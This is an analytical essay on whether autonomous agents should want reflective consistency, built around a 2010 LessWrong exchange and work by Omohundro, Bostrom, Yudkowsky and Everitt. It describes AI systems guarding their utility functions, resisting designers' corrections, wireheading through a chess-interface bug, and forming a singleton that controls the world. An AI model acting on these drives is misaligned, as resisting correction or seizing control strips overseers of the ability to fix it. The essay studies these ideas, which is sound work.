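# Should an autonomous agent want to become reflectively consistent?

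## What preference, autonomy and reflective consistency mean

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants, such as a person, a firm, or perhaps a computer program. Most agents change over time. People's tastes shift with age, institutions lose sight of their founders' purposes, and a program that can rewrite its own code may end up pursuing something new. Reflective consistency here means an agent's ability to keep its preference from changing. A reflectively consistent agent preserves what it now judges best, both in itself and in any agents it creates. Philosophers and AI theorists disagree about whether an agent that lacks this ability should want to acquire it.

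Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, claimed that a large class of autonomous agents "that are not reflectively consistent want to become such". Failing that, he added, they want to construct a singleton (a single agency with the final say over what happens) that is reflectively consistent and shares their preference. He made the claim in the comments under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, a post of 15 March 2010. Another commenter, rwallace, offered himself as a counterexample: "I don't want to become reflectively consistent in the sense you're using the phrase." His reasons had to do with ethics and doubt about his own rankings.

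The post, whose author is now anonymous, was about Friendly AI, the project of building an AI that acts on human values even when it is far more capable than its makers. It proposed an easier target, an AI that interprets goals as people intend them and picks up no unforeseen subgoals. In the comments, rwallace argued that friendliness is largely a matter of getting machines to understand what people want. Nesov replied that a machine could understand this perfectly and not care, and that the real problem was to preserve human preference. They then argued about whether a sufficiently capable AI would lock in whatever preference it had. Nesov expected any autonomous agent to do this unless its designers knew enough to prevent it, while rwallace expected it only of a program written to do so. When the discussion turned from machines to people, Nesov granted that humans are not reflectively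 consistent and asked, "but is it good?" The claim and the counterexample came soon afterwards. The two never agreed, and each accused the other of misusing words, so the terms need careful definition.

### Preference and utility

*Preferences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent prefers one thing to another. Suppose a woman owns a field that could become an orchard, a meadow or a car park. She prefers the orchard to the meadow and the meadow to the car park. Her preferences are complete if, for any two of these outcomes, she either prefers one or counts them as equally good. They are transitive if she also prefers the orchard to the car park.

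If we know only her ranking, any three descending numbers would describe it, but they wouldn't show how much better one outcome is than the next. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to get that information from choices between gambles. We can offer the woman a choice between the meadow for certain and a gamble that yields the orchard with probability p and the car park otherwise. We then raise p until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.7, and we give the orchard a utility of 1 and the car park 0, the meadow's utility must be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

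We can now use these numbers to predict her other choices. Suppose a planner proposes a scheme with an even chance of ending in an orchard or a car park. Its expected utility is 0.5, so she keeps the meadow. If the chance of the orchard were 80 per cent, she would accept. Such an assignment of numbers to outcomes is called a utility function. It comes from her preferences and adds nothing to them, so she would choose the same way if we multiplied all three numbers by a hundred and added twenty. The construction requires her preferences to satisfy certain axioms. They must be complete and transitive, there must be some value of p at which she is indifferent, and mixing the same third possibility into two options must never reverse her ranking of them.

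Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Objects of revealed preference* that many economists assume utilities reduce to dispositions to choose. On this view, if the woman is disposed to sign a lease with a parking company when she could have planted trees, she prefers the car park. Nesov, by contrast, described preference in the discussion of *The problem of pseudofriendliness* as what an agent would want on reflection, given unlimited computing power. Neither its present likes nor its actual behaviour settles what it prefers. He compared preference to the meaning of a computer program, which the source code determines even where nobody could work it out by reading the code. On Nesov's account, the woman may sign the lease against her own preference and never find out.

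An agent can therefore change its mind a great deal without changing its preference. Another commenter asked Nesov whether a religious believer with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics (having their body frozen in the hope of later revival). Nesov answered that preference is distinct from belief, which allows such a conversion. He proposed that two agents have the same preference if, on reflection, they would agree about what should be done in every state of knowledge.

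One critic in the thread objected that defining human preference as whatever a human prefers on reflection is a tautology. Nesov agreed, since he thought sane definitions usually are tautologies, but admitted that he could not yet state mathematically what "prefer on reflection" means. This is a problem because any claim about what an agent prefers, in his sense, is a claim about the result of a process that nobody can run, and it assumes that the process has a single result.

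### Nesov's two thresholds

Nesov explained his claim by quoting a blog post, *Friendly AI: a vector for human preference*, which describes two thresholds in the ability of intelligent agents.

The lower threshold is autonomy. An agent is autonomous when it has "a prospect of open-ended development" and a chance of significantly influencing the whole world. This is much more than acting on one's own initiative, the everyday meaning. Humanity as a whole qualifies, and small groups of clever people probably would too if they lived much longer than people do. Elsewhere in the thread Nesov allowed that an individual human does not qualify. Mice don't either, though he thought they have preferences. The passage also specifies that an autonomous agent might come to influence the world by building or becoming a reflectively consistent agent, so the link between autonomy and consistency is partly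 a matter of definition.

Reflective consistency is the higher threshold, which an agent reaches when it can preserve its preference, carrying it into the future "without creating different-preference free-running agents". The owner of the field falls short if thirty years of city driving would leave her preferring parking spaces to apple trees, and she could neither prevent this change nor, as she is now, approve of it. Such a change is preference drift. Learning that the meadow floods every spring, and planting trees for that reason, is not drift, because what she wants has stayed the same. She also falls short if she puts the field into a trust and the trustees, once in charge, care only about revenue.

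According to Nesov, an agent that is autonomous but not reflectively consistent has two main defects. It cannot control its own drift, and it cannot effectively stop reflectively consistent agents with other preferences from taking over the future. Becoming reflectively consistent fixes the drift but only partly removes the danger from those agents.

The definition concerns an agent's ability to keep its preference. An agent might strongly want to keep its preference but have no means of doing so, and Nesov thought humanity was roughly in this position. The definition also doesn't mention a single overriding goal. Before Nesov quoted the passage, rwallace had taken the property under discussion to be an obsession with one goal, pursued by any crime necessary. He then complained that the passage gave new meanings to both "autonomous" and "reflectively consistent".

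### Other senses of reflective consistency

The phrase has other uses in the same circles, and an argument that works for one use can fail for another. The best-known use comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas about Friendly AI the thread was debating. An agent that rewrites its own code in effect builds a successor and hands over to it, so one can ask which successors it would agree to build. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it would approve of a successor with the same design as itself. In *Reflective stability*, he reserves "stable" for a more demanding condition: an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect.

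His example of the difference is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option it considers good enough. Suppose the owner of the field appoints a machine to manage it. The machine uses her utilities (orchard 1, meadow 0.7, car park 0) and accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.6. It then has to approve its own replacement. It can approve another satisficer with the same utilities and cut-off, because that agent would choose the orchard or the meadow, and either is good enough. But it can also approve a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, because the maximiser would plant the orchard. The machine is reflectively consistent because it would accept a successor of its own kind, but it is not reflectively stable because it might also accept a successor of a different kind.

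A maximiser in the same position would choose another maximiser that would get the orchard over a satisficer that might stop at the meadow. Yudkowsky's own example is a machine that values only paperclips. It builds only successors that also value paperclips, so its values are stable.

If the satisficer hands the field to a maximiser with the same utilities, it changes its design but keeps its preference, which Nesov's definition allows. But it could also choose a successor with a different preference, one that likes meadows best, car parks next and orchards least. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the meadow will thrive under this successor's care, and otherwise it will build a car park, the expected utility by the satisficer's own utilities is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.665, which is good enough. The satisficer may therefore create an agent that Nesov's definition excludes while remaining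 consistent in Yudkowsky's sense.

Later researchers have mostly studied which features of an agent survive self-modification. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) applies Yudkowsky's notion of stability to individual properties. A property of an AI system is stable if the system would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. Researchers who study this mathematically say that a design "tiles" when it persists from each version of the agent to the next. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that it is hard to guarantee that a single property will persist, because every other property the proof relies on has to persist too.

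Reflective consistency also has a narrower meaning that applies to decision theories, the rules by which agents get from beliefs and preferences to actions. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it. Causal decision theory, on which an agent picks the act with the best causal consequences, is not reflectively consistent. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts a million pounds in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. An open box beside it holds a thousand pounds. Once the boxes are in place, an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both, since its choice can no longer affect what they contain, and it almost always gets only a thousand pounds. But if the same agent can rewrite itself before the predictor inspects it, its design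 does affect the contents, so it will turn itself into an agent that takes only the closed box. It still wants as much money as possible, so the rewrite changes its decision theory but not its preference.

Participants in LessWrong discussions have also called an agent reflectively consistent if it acts as a reflectively consistent agent would. The trouble with this use is that a person can resolve once and for all to follow an abstract theory of choice and still do something else when the moment comes. Orderly behaviour also would not show that an agent was consistent in Nesov's sense, because his notion of preference does not depend on how the agent acts.

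None of these properties determines what an agent values. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines that somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the killings and judges them bad by his current values. For the same reason, the paperclip machine would refuse a pill that made it care about human welfare. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could be expected to correct a mistake about physics as it became more capable, but would not correct the wrong values, because by its own standards they are not wrong.

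### Three questions in one

The debate over Nesov's claim conflates three questions. Do autonomous agents that lack reflective consistency in fact want it? Does rationality require them to want it? Would it be good for them?

Nesov's sentence seems to answer whether agents want to be reflectively consistent, and rwallace took it that way, replying that he had no such want. If the claim is about what agents consciously want or try to get, a sincere report like this from an autonomous agent would count against it. But by preference Nesov means what an agent would judge on ideal reflection, and in that sense a person can be wrong about whether he wants to be consistent. The claim is then much harder to refute, but it also predicts much less, because knowing that an agent would favour consistency after unlimited thought tells us little about what it will do after the limited thinking it actually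 does.

Observing agents cannot settle whether rationality requires them to want reflective consistency, because that is a question about standards. The owner of the field may know that city life will change her and feel no urge to prevent it. To call her irrational, one has to show that she is breaking a rule that binds her, such as the rule that whoever has a goal must take the means to it, and that this rule covers goals she is going to lose.

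Whether consistency would be good depends on whose standard applies. The paperclip machine would judge it excellent to keep its values, even though this would be a disaster for everybody else. Yudkowsky notes that this confuses people because they hear "reflective stability" as praise. When Nesov asked whether human inconsistency is good, he meant good in the judgement of the humans concerned, on reflection. His question about goodness is therefore very close to his claim about wanting, since he uses "preference" to mean what an agent judges best on reflection.

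## The case that an inconsistent agent will want to become consistent

In his exchange with rwallace, Nesov said little about why an agent that lacks reflective consistency would want it. He called the tendency to lock in one's present preference "a basic drive", a term that comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. An agent judges possible futures by the preference it has now.
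2. How it acts later will depend on the preference it has then.
3. If its preference drifts, its later actions will therefore tend to bring about futures that it now ranks lower.
4. So it has a reason to stop the drift, provided that this costs less than the drift would.

The owner of the field wants an orchard at thirty but expects that city life will make her prefer a car park by sixty. Because she will be signing the leases at sixty, the field will probably be paved, which is the worst outcome by her present ranking. At thirty, she therefore has a reason to keep her preference from changing. She could instead let it change and bind herself in advance, for example with a covenant that forbids anyone to pave the field. That would be enough if paving were the only decision that mattered, but she can't write a covenant for every decision of the next thirty years. If she still wants an orchard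 at sixty, she won't need one.

For the same reason, Gandhi in Yudkowsky's example refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, even though he would be pleased with himself after taking it.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this reasoning to AI systems that can change their own software or hardware. Such a system has a lot to gain from improving itself, since a better algorithm helps it for as long as it exists. But a change that subtly alters its goals does lasting damage by its present standards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. It then works against everything it used to want. He expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely before they change anything, to represent their goals explicitly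 as a utility function, and to guard that function. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. A robot that wants only to win chess games would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) counts it among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent has reason to pursue, whatever it ultimately wants. Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. He also thinks keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, so long as the remaining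 copies still have the same goals.

Bostrom also warns that the word "drive" can mislead, because an agent may have a reason to prevent drift without feeling an urge to do so or noticing the reason. Most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to notice such reasons. The argument therefore supports a fairly confident prediction about capable agents that plan far ahead, and a much weaker one about other agents.

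### What drift costs

An agent has to weigh what it gives up by preventing drift against what it loses by letting drift happen, and a small model shows how much that loss can vary. Suppose that an agent gains 1 unit of value a year for 50 years, as long as its preference lasts. Each year, before that year's gain arrives, its preference has a 2 per cent chance of drifting permanently. Whatever the agent does after that is worth nothing by its original preference.

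Without drift the agent would gain 50. With drift, the chance that it still has its original preference is 0.98 in the first year, 0.98² in the second, and so on. By the tenth year the chance is 82 per cent, and by the fiftieth it is 36 per cent. The agent's expected total is the sum of these chances:

0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.98 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) / 0.02 ≈ 31.2

Drift therefore lowers the agent's expected total by 18.8, more than a third of what it would be without drift, so the agent would give up as much as 18.8 at the start to eliminate drift completely. If it could only halve the yearly chance of drift to 1 per cent, its expected total would rise to 39.1, so it would give up as much as 7.9 to do that.

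These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a drifted self achieves nothing the original agent cares about, when often it would achieve a good deal. If the owner of the field comes to prefer meadows, each year is still worth 0.7 by her original utilities. But Omohundro's book-lover is worse off than the model assumes, because a book-burner destroys what the book-lover valued.

| Value of each year after drift, by the original preference | Expected total over 50 years | Most the agent would pay to stop drift |
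|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (almost the same goals) | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 (a meadow in place of an orchard) | 44.3 | 5.7 |
| 0 (nothing of value) | 31.2 | 18.8 |
| −1 (goals reversed) | 12.3 | 37.7 |

The chance of drift is the same in every row, but the agent has twenty times as strong a reason to prevent it in the last row as in the first. Gandhi's pill belongs at the bottom of the table. Ordinary changes of taste in middle age are probably much nearer the top. Someone who expects only those could accept the whole four-step argument and still do nothing, because she would lose more than 1.9 by making any serious attempt to keep her preferences from changing. She might spend years on self-study, or reject useful improvements because she can't be sure they are safe.

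### Whose values judge the future

The model values all fifty years by the preference the agent has at the start, and the argument needs this assumption. To see what it contributes, let sₜ be the state of the world at time t and let Vₜ be the agent's values at that time, so that V₀ stands for its values today. An agent of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind tries to maximise

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)],

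the expected sum, over all future times, of what each state is worth by today's values. We can also imagine an agent that maximises

E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)],

where the values it has at each time judge the state of the world at that time. If its values never change, the two sums are equal. They come apart as soon as it can influence what it will value.

Suppose an orchard is worth 1 unit of value a year to its owner, except that frost ruins it one year in ten and makes it worth nothing that year. Over ten years she can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9 units. Somebody offers her a pill that would make her love car parks, which frost doesn't damage, as much as she loves orchards today. Ten years of car park are worth 0 by her current values and 10 by the values she would have after taking the pill. She therefore refuses the pill if she maximises value as she judges it now, but takes it if she maximises value as she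 will judge it at the time. In the second case, she would do even better with a pill that made her perfectly satisfied with any field, because she could then stop looking after it.

An agent of this second type would use control over its own preferences to make itself easy to please. The argument for consistency therefore applies only to agents that judge the future by their present values. Many people seem to do some of both, as when they save for a retirement whose pleasures don't yet appeal to them. It is a separate question whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, and some philosophers deny that dropping a goal is a mistake.

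Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyzed mathematically how agents with different ways of valuing the future would treat the chance to rewrite themselves. In their model, the agent and its environment take turns, with the agent acting and the environment giving it something to perceive. Each action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the policy (the rule for selecting actions) or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a constant discount factor γ. An agent's performance is the discounted utility it can really expect to collect, according to the utility function it started with.

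The running example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the AI can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, like the owner who swallows the pill. They prove that typing the command is optimal for such an agent, because it then scores 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Afterwards it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and it may be hard to stop.

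An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but it predicts that future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions even if it modified itself. It is therefore indifferent between typing the self-modification command with a chess move and making the same move without it, so it might accidentally destroy its ability to play chess. In terms of the four steps, it judges by its present preference but overlooks that its later conduct depends on what it becomes.

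A realistic agent avoids both errors because it uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self would behave. A realistic chess AI would leave the bug alone, because a successor that was satisfied with every position would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that do no harm by its original standards. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, leaving open whether others do.

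Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and evaluates them with its current utility function. They concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents are defined as maximising the quantity that measures performance. I think the two failures are more informative, because they show that intelligence and a clear goal are not enough to make an agent preserve that goal.

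The theorem about realistic agents is also narrower than Nesov's claim. It covers changes that an agent chooses to make, but not drift, which the agent doesn't control. It also assumes that the agent already has a definite utility function and an optimal policy, so it shows that such an agent won't discard its preference, but not that an agent with an unclear or unstable preference will try to fix it. That conclusion still depends on the four-step argument and on the assumption that the agent can find a remedy it has the resources to carry out.

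### When an agent would change its own goals

Everitt and colleagues assume in their proofs that self-modification has no direct effect on what the agent perceives or on its utility. This means that nobody else reacts to the agent's goals, and that the agent cares what its goals are only because of what they lead it to do. If either assumption fails, an agent may decide to change its goals even though it judges everything by its present ones. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for such cases.

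Some reasons for an agent to change its goals involve bargains and threats. In his talk, Omohundro describes an agent that makes itself value retribution against anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and then reveals the change to deter attackers. He credits this case to Carl Shulman. Bostrom gives a friendlier example, in which an agent adopts keeping promises as a final goal and lets others verify this so that they will make deals with it. Other parties might also offer rewards or threaten punishments to get an agent to change. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a system defeated in war would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.

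The owner of the field could be in this position. Suppose a creditor will turn the field into a car park unless she takes a pill that makes her like meadows best. Taking the pill leads to a meadow, which she currently values at 0.7, and refusing leads to a car park, which she currently values at 0, so she takes the pill.

In other cases, the agent has goals about its own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Omohundro gives a deliberately odd example of a utility function that equals the total time for which the function stored inside the system has the value zero. The best way to maximise this utility is to overwrite the stored function with zero. Both writers add that an agent may do better by deleting part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision.

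Omohundro thinks situations in which a system wants to change its utility function are rare, and he predicts in his abstract that "almost all systems" will protect theirs. This rarity is plausible for the self-referring function and for storage, but less obvious for bargains and threats, which an agent might face constantly if others around it could inspect its goals.

In each of these cases, however, the agent changes its preference because it expects the change to serve its current preference, so the change is not drift. To do this safely, the agent needs enough control to make only that change. The cases therefore count against the prediction that agents will always keep their preferences unchanged, but not against the prediction that agents will want the ability to do so, which is what Nesov's definition of reflective consistency concerns.

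Humans are a harder case because, as Bostrom observes, we often seem happy to let our final goals drift. He suggests that this may be because we don't know precisely what those goals are. If so, we have reason to be careful about fixing them. Someone who froze her present wants might preserve a mistake about her preference, in Nesov's sense of what she would judge best on ideal reflection. Bostrom also describes people who don't especially like children but decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He thinks some of them may already value becoming a person who cares in this way, so their present goals would support the change. Other people may want to leave room for their values to develop.

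### Consistency as an attractor

In another LessWrong discussion, Nesov went further and described reflectively consistent agents as a natural attractor "where all agents tend to end up", adding that the agents themselves would find this desirable. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points and then stays in. For consistency to be an attractor, inconsistent agents must tend to become consistent, and consistent agents must remain so.

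The idea that consistent agents stay as they are is well supported. They can preserve their preferences and, apart from the special cases above, have a reason to do so. The result on realistic agents also supports this idea.

Showing that inconsistent agents move towards consistency is harder, but Omohundro offers one mechanism. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, wasting time and energy, and other agents could profit from this. Competition in markets and in nature creates pressure to remove such weaknesses, but only those that some rival is currently exploiting. Omohundro argues that a machine that examines its own design will look for every weakness and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. He concludes that rational systems are "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve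 themselves.

This process removes conflict among the preferences an agent has at one time, but it doesn't address drift, which is change in those preferences over time. An agent could have one consistent ranking of the three cities on Monday and a different consistent ranking on Tuesday, and no trader who dealt with it on a single day could exploit it. Even the pressure to resolve conflicts at a single time may be weak. Bostrom points out that agents with incoherent beliefs have little to lose if they don't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and that they save the effort of making their beliefs coherent.

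So the case for movement towards consistency rests mainly on the agent's reason to stop its own drift, and the agent has to act on that reason before its preference changes. Suppose the agent in the drift model needs twenty years to learn how to make its preference permanent. The chance that its original preference survives until then is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. In the remaining third of cases, the agent can preserve only a preference that its earlier self didn't have.

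It will probably use that ability anyway, because the four-step argument is available to an agent at every moment of its life. At thirty, the owner of the field has a reason to preserve her love of orchards. If she fails, she has an equally good reason at sixty to preserve her liking for car parks. Nesov listed drift before the onset of consistency as one way an autonomous agent can fail to secure what it originally preferred. Even the hedonistic chess AI may eventually stop changing its preferences, because once it has given itself a perfect score, it may try to stop anyone from restoring its old utility function. If agents do tend towards consistency, then an agent's present preference may be a poor guide to the one it will finally keep.

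### Good and bad preferences are equally stable

Consistency is also no evidence that a preference is worth keeping. The paperclip machine has as much reason to protect its values as Gandhi has to protect his, so Yudkowsky calls the choice of utility function a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom".

Yudkowsky thinks the same holds for some features other than values. An agent that starts with strange prior probabilities (its degrees of belief before seeing any evidence) will by default build successors that start from the same ones or from versions updated on what it has learned. The agent considers these the most reasonable probabilities to use.

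Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, the range of stable preferences is wide. An extremely capable machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and it would have the same instrumental reason as Gandhi to protect its goal. Some preferences do undermine themselves. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and Omohundro's self-referring utility function leads an agent to destroy that function. But many terrible preferences don't undermine themselves, so these exceptions don't rule them out.

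Such an agent's stable preference can be a serious drawback for the people who build it. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. They expect similar trouble when designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value. The agent will see those changes as a loss according to its initial function, so it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

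## The case for building a singleton

Suppose the owner of the field finds a way to make her love of orchards permanent. She will never sign a lease with the parking company, but she may still lose the orchard. A neighbour could divert the stream that waters it, the council could force her to sell, or her heirs could pave the field after she dies. Fixing her preference controls only her own actions. If she cares about the field, she has a reason to set up something that will protect it from everybody, including her future self.

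Nesov's claim includes the alternative of building a singleton that shares the agent's preference. For humanity, building one may be more practical. People write programs all the time, but they can't rewrite their own brains, and humanity as a whole has no single design to edit.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent all internal and external threats to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

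A singleton need not look like a government. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that its subjects hardly notice because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as security. A singleton may not even have a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, they would jointly count as one. A world where everyone followed one moral code that told them to favour its other followers might also count. Many agents with different goals can live inside a singleton, as they do in a liberal state.

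A singleton with the right preference would address both dangers Nesov saw for an inconsistent agent, its own drift and a takeover by consistent agents with other preferences. The singleton would hold the preference outside the agent that might drift, and no rival could displace the singleton.

The blog post that Nesov quoted gives four possible outcomes for an agent that is autonomous but not consistent:

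1. Its preference drifts before it becomes consistent, so it ends up preserving something other than what it started with.
2. It creates another inconsistent autonomous agent with a different preference, and this may eventually lead to a consistent agent with that preference.
3. It tries to build a consistent agent that shares its preference, makes a mistake, and produces a consistent agent with the wrong one.
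4. It succeeds in building or becoming a consistent agent with its own preference.

The attempt to build a singleton makes the third outcome possible. The post applies the list to humanity and adds that an inconsistent autonomous AI would face the same risks again, even if it shared human preference exactly on its first day. If people had a 70 per cent chance of giving such an AI the right preference, and the AI had a 70 per cent chance of keeping it until it became consistent, the chance of both would be only 49 per cent. The post therefore concludes that a Friendly AI has to be consistent from the start.

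The list omits a future in which no agent ever locks in a preference and many agents keep competing. Bostrom thinks life that began on Earth will probably form a singleton, but he considers it an open question.

### Is every wish about all time?

When rwallace said he did not want to become reflectively consistent, Nesov replied in the comments on *The problem of pseudofriendliness* by asking what he did want. Nesov argued that whatever rwallace wanted was "an implicit consistent statement about all time", so the most general way to grant it would be to establish a reflectively consistent singleton that carried out this statement for the whole future.

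A wish is easy to turn into a statement about all time. Suppose the owner of the field wants an orchard for as long as she lives and doesn't care what happens afterwards. We can rank complete histories of the world by how many years of orchard she gets in her lifetime, and count two histories as equally good if they differ only after her death. Her wish now covers the year 3000, but only by treating everything that happens then as irrelevant. By using the word "consistent", Nesov also assumes a single ranking of all outcomes, and rwallace doubted that he had one.

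A singleton still might not serve her best. Suppose she expects to live another forty years, and a well-drafted trust has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the orchard that long. A singleton that worked as intended would have a 99 per cent chance, but she has only an even chance of building it correctly, and a faulty one would pave the field. The singleton gives her a 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5 per cent, chance of keeping the orchard, so she should choose the trust. Nesov was talking about a wish that somebody grants, and if a genie offered to give her a flawless singleton, this argument would give her no reason to refuse. But if she has to build it herself, she takes a large risk to protect the orchard for centuries that she doesn't care about.

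The answer changes if her preference extends further into the future. A trust that fails at the same rate has only a 0.9²⁵, or 7 per cent, chance of lasting a thousand years. Someone who wants orchards to exist in a thousand years, or who hopes to live that long, may therefore do better with the risky singleton. Nesov's argument works best for preferences about the distant future.

A preference against being ruled raises a different problem. If the woman only wants not to be pushed around, the unobtrusive kind of singleton Bostrom describes could satisfy her by leaving her alone and stopping others from interfering. But she may object to anyone having the power to push her around, even if they never use it, just as a servant may object to having even a kind master. No ruler can satisfy this preference by ruling well, and a singleton that gave up its power to please her could no longer keep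 rivals from taking its place. She might accept another kind Bostrom describes, which has no ruler and in which everyone already shares the same values, but she can't build that kind by herself.

It was interference that rwallace objected to. He would prefer people not to die, he said, but if some of them chose to, he would not prevent them by force or authorise anyone else to. He therefore would not wish for a genie that always prevents death "no matter what". Nesov answered that he had imposed an artificial limit on the genie, which could just as well prevent deaths on some condition, such as that the person wanted to live: "the FAI can compute its ifs". (FAI is short for Friendly AI.)

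This answers the example well, because a preference can contain as many exceptions as its owner likes, and a capable enough machine could apply them all. But conditions on what the singleton does once it is in power can't change how it got there. If rwallace also objects to anyone using force to establish a singleton, he has to count that force against a history when he ranks it, and he may prefer a history in which nobody builds one.

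Another participant had assumed that a Friendly AI would guarantee that humans survived and thrived, and asked whether this implied taking over the universe and "forestalling all other possibilities". Nesov said that it did, but that a singleton doesn't rule out possibilities any more than the laws of a deterministic world do, and people can have free will in such a world. He thought a Friendly singleton would even improve on those laws, because if someone would regret the absence of a possibility strongly enough, the singleton would bring about that possibility or something better.

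The comparison with gravity helps with a worry about free will, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to being ruled. Gravity has no plans for her and doesn't respond to resistance, while a singleton may have both the motive and the means to do so. The critic replied that Nesov spoke of Friendly AI "as if it were magic", able to do things simply by definition, and that people's goals sometimes conflict. If one person wants an orchard and her neighbour wants a car park on the same field, no singleton can give them both what they want. Nesov compared his method to school geometry, where one assumes that a figure has been drawn, works out what properties it must have, and then constructs it. The critic objected that it is tricky to assume a Friendly AI when its possibility is in dispute. Nobody has yet completed the final step of Nesov's method by constructing one.

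### A future with many agents

Bostrom wants a good singleton because independent powers may fail to coordinate. They may run ruinous arms races, or race each other into space and burn up resources that everybody could have shared. But he also warns that a singleton makes a whole civilisation depend on one power. When one state among many ruins its economy, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

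In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts and talks, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which many agents compete. He thinks each age mostly inherits a stock of innovations, which contain values as well as beliefs. Competition adds to this stock, and he expects values to keep changing as it grows. Those from an earlier age who can no longer compete would still own something, because later agents would probably enforce limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on.

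This doesn't depend on goodwill. Hanson says economists understand well how thoroughly selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but not vastly more.

He also doubts that one group could get far enough ahead of the rest to take over. His test case is Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools meant to help it build better tools, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw where computers were going long before most people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a 2011 debate he said there was a small chance that a single AI project could take over the world, and that it was worth having people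 work on that risk. If he is right, the danger of a takeover that Nesov describes is less pressing, but a singleton is also harder to build.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he valued that would still exist in a future where almost nobody valued it. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky argued, people should be willing to take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wants it to be. As an example of a change in values he expected, he said that human minds running as software might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them were still alive, which didn't seem terrible to him.

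The example is mild, and much of the disagreement depends on whether it is typical. In the drift model's terms, Hanson seems to expect futures that keep much of their value by present standards, while Yudkowsky fears futures that are worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky also thinks cooperation among selfish AIs could be bad for people. If the AIs could inspect each other's source code, they might cooperate well enough to easily cut humans out of the legal system that Hanson's property rights depend on.

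### Can anyone transfer a preference?

A singleton protects an agent's preference only if the agent can get that preference into it. Nobody knows human preference, in Nesov's idealised sense, or can write it down. Nesov argued that a builder doesn't have to understand it. A programmer can translate a program into another machine language without knowing what the program does, and still be sure the translation will do the same thing. A builder might likewise pass human preference on to an AI in the form people already have it, and leave the AI to work out what follows.

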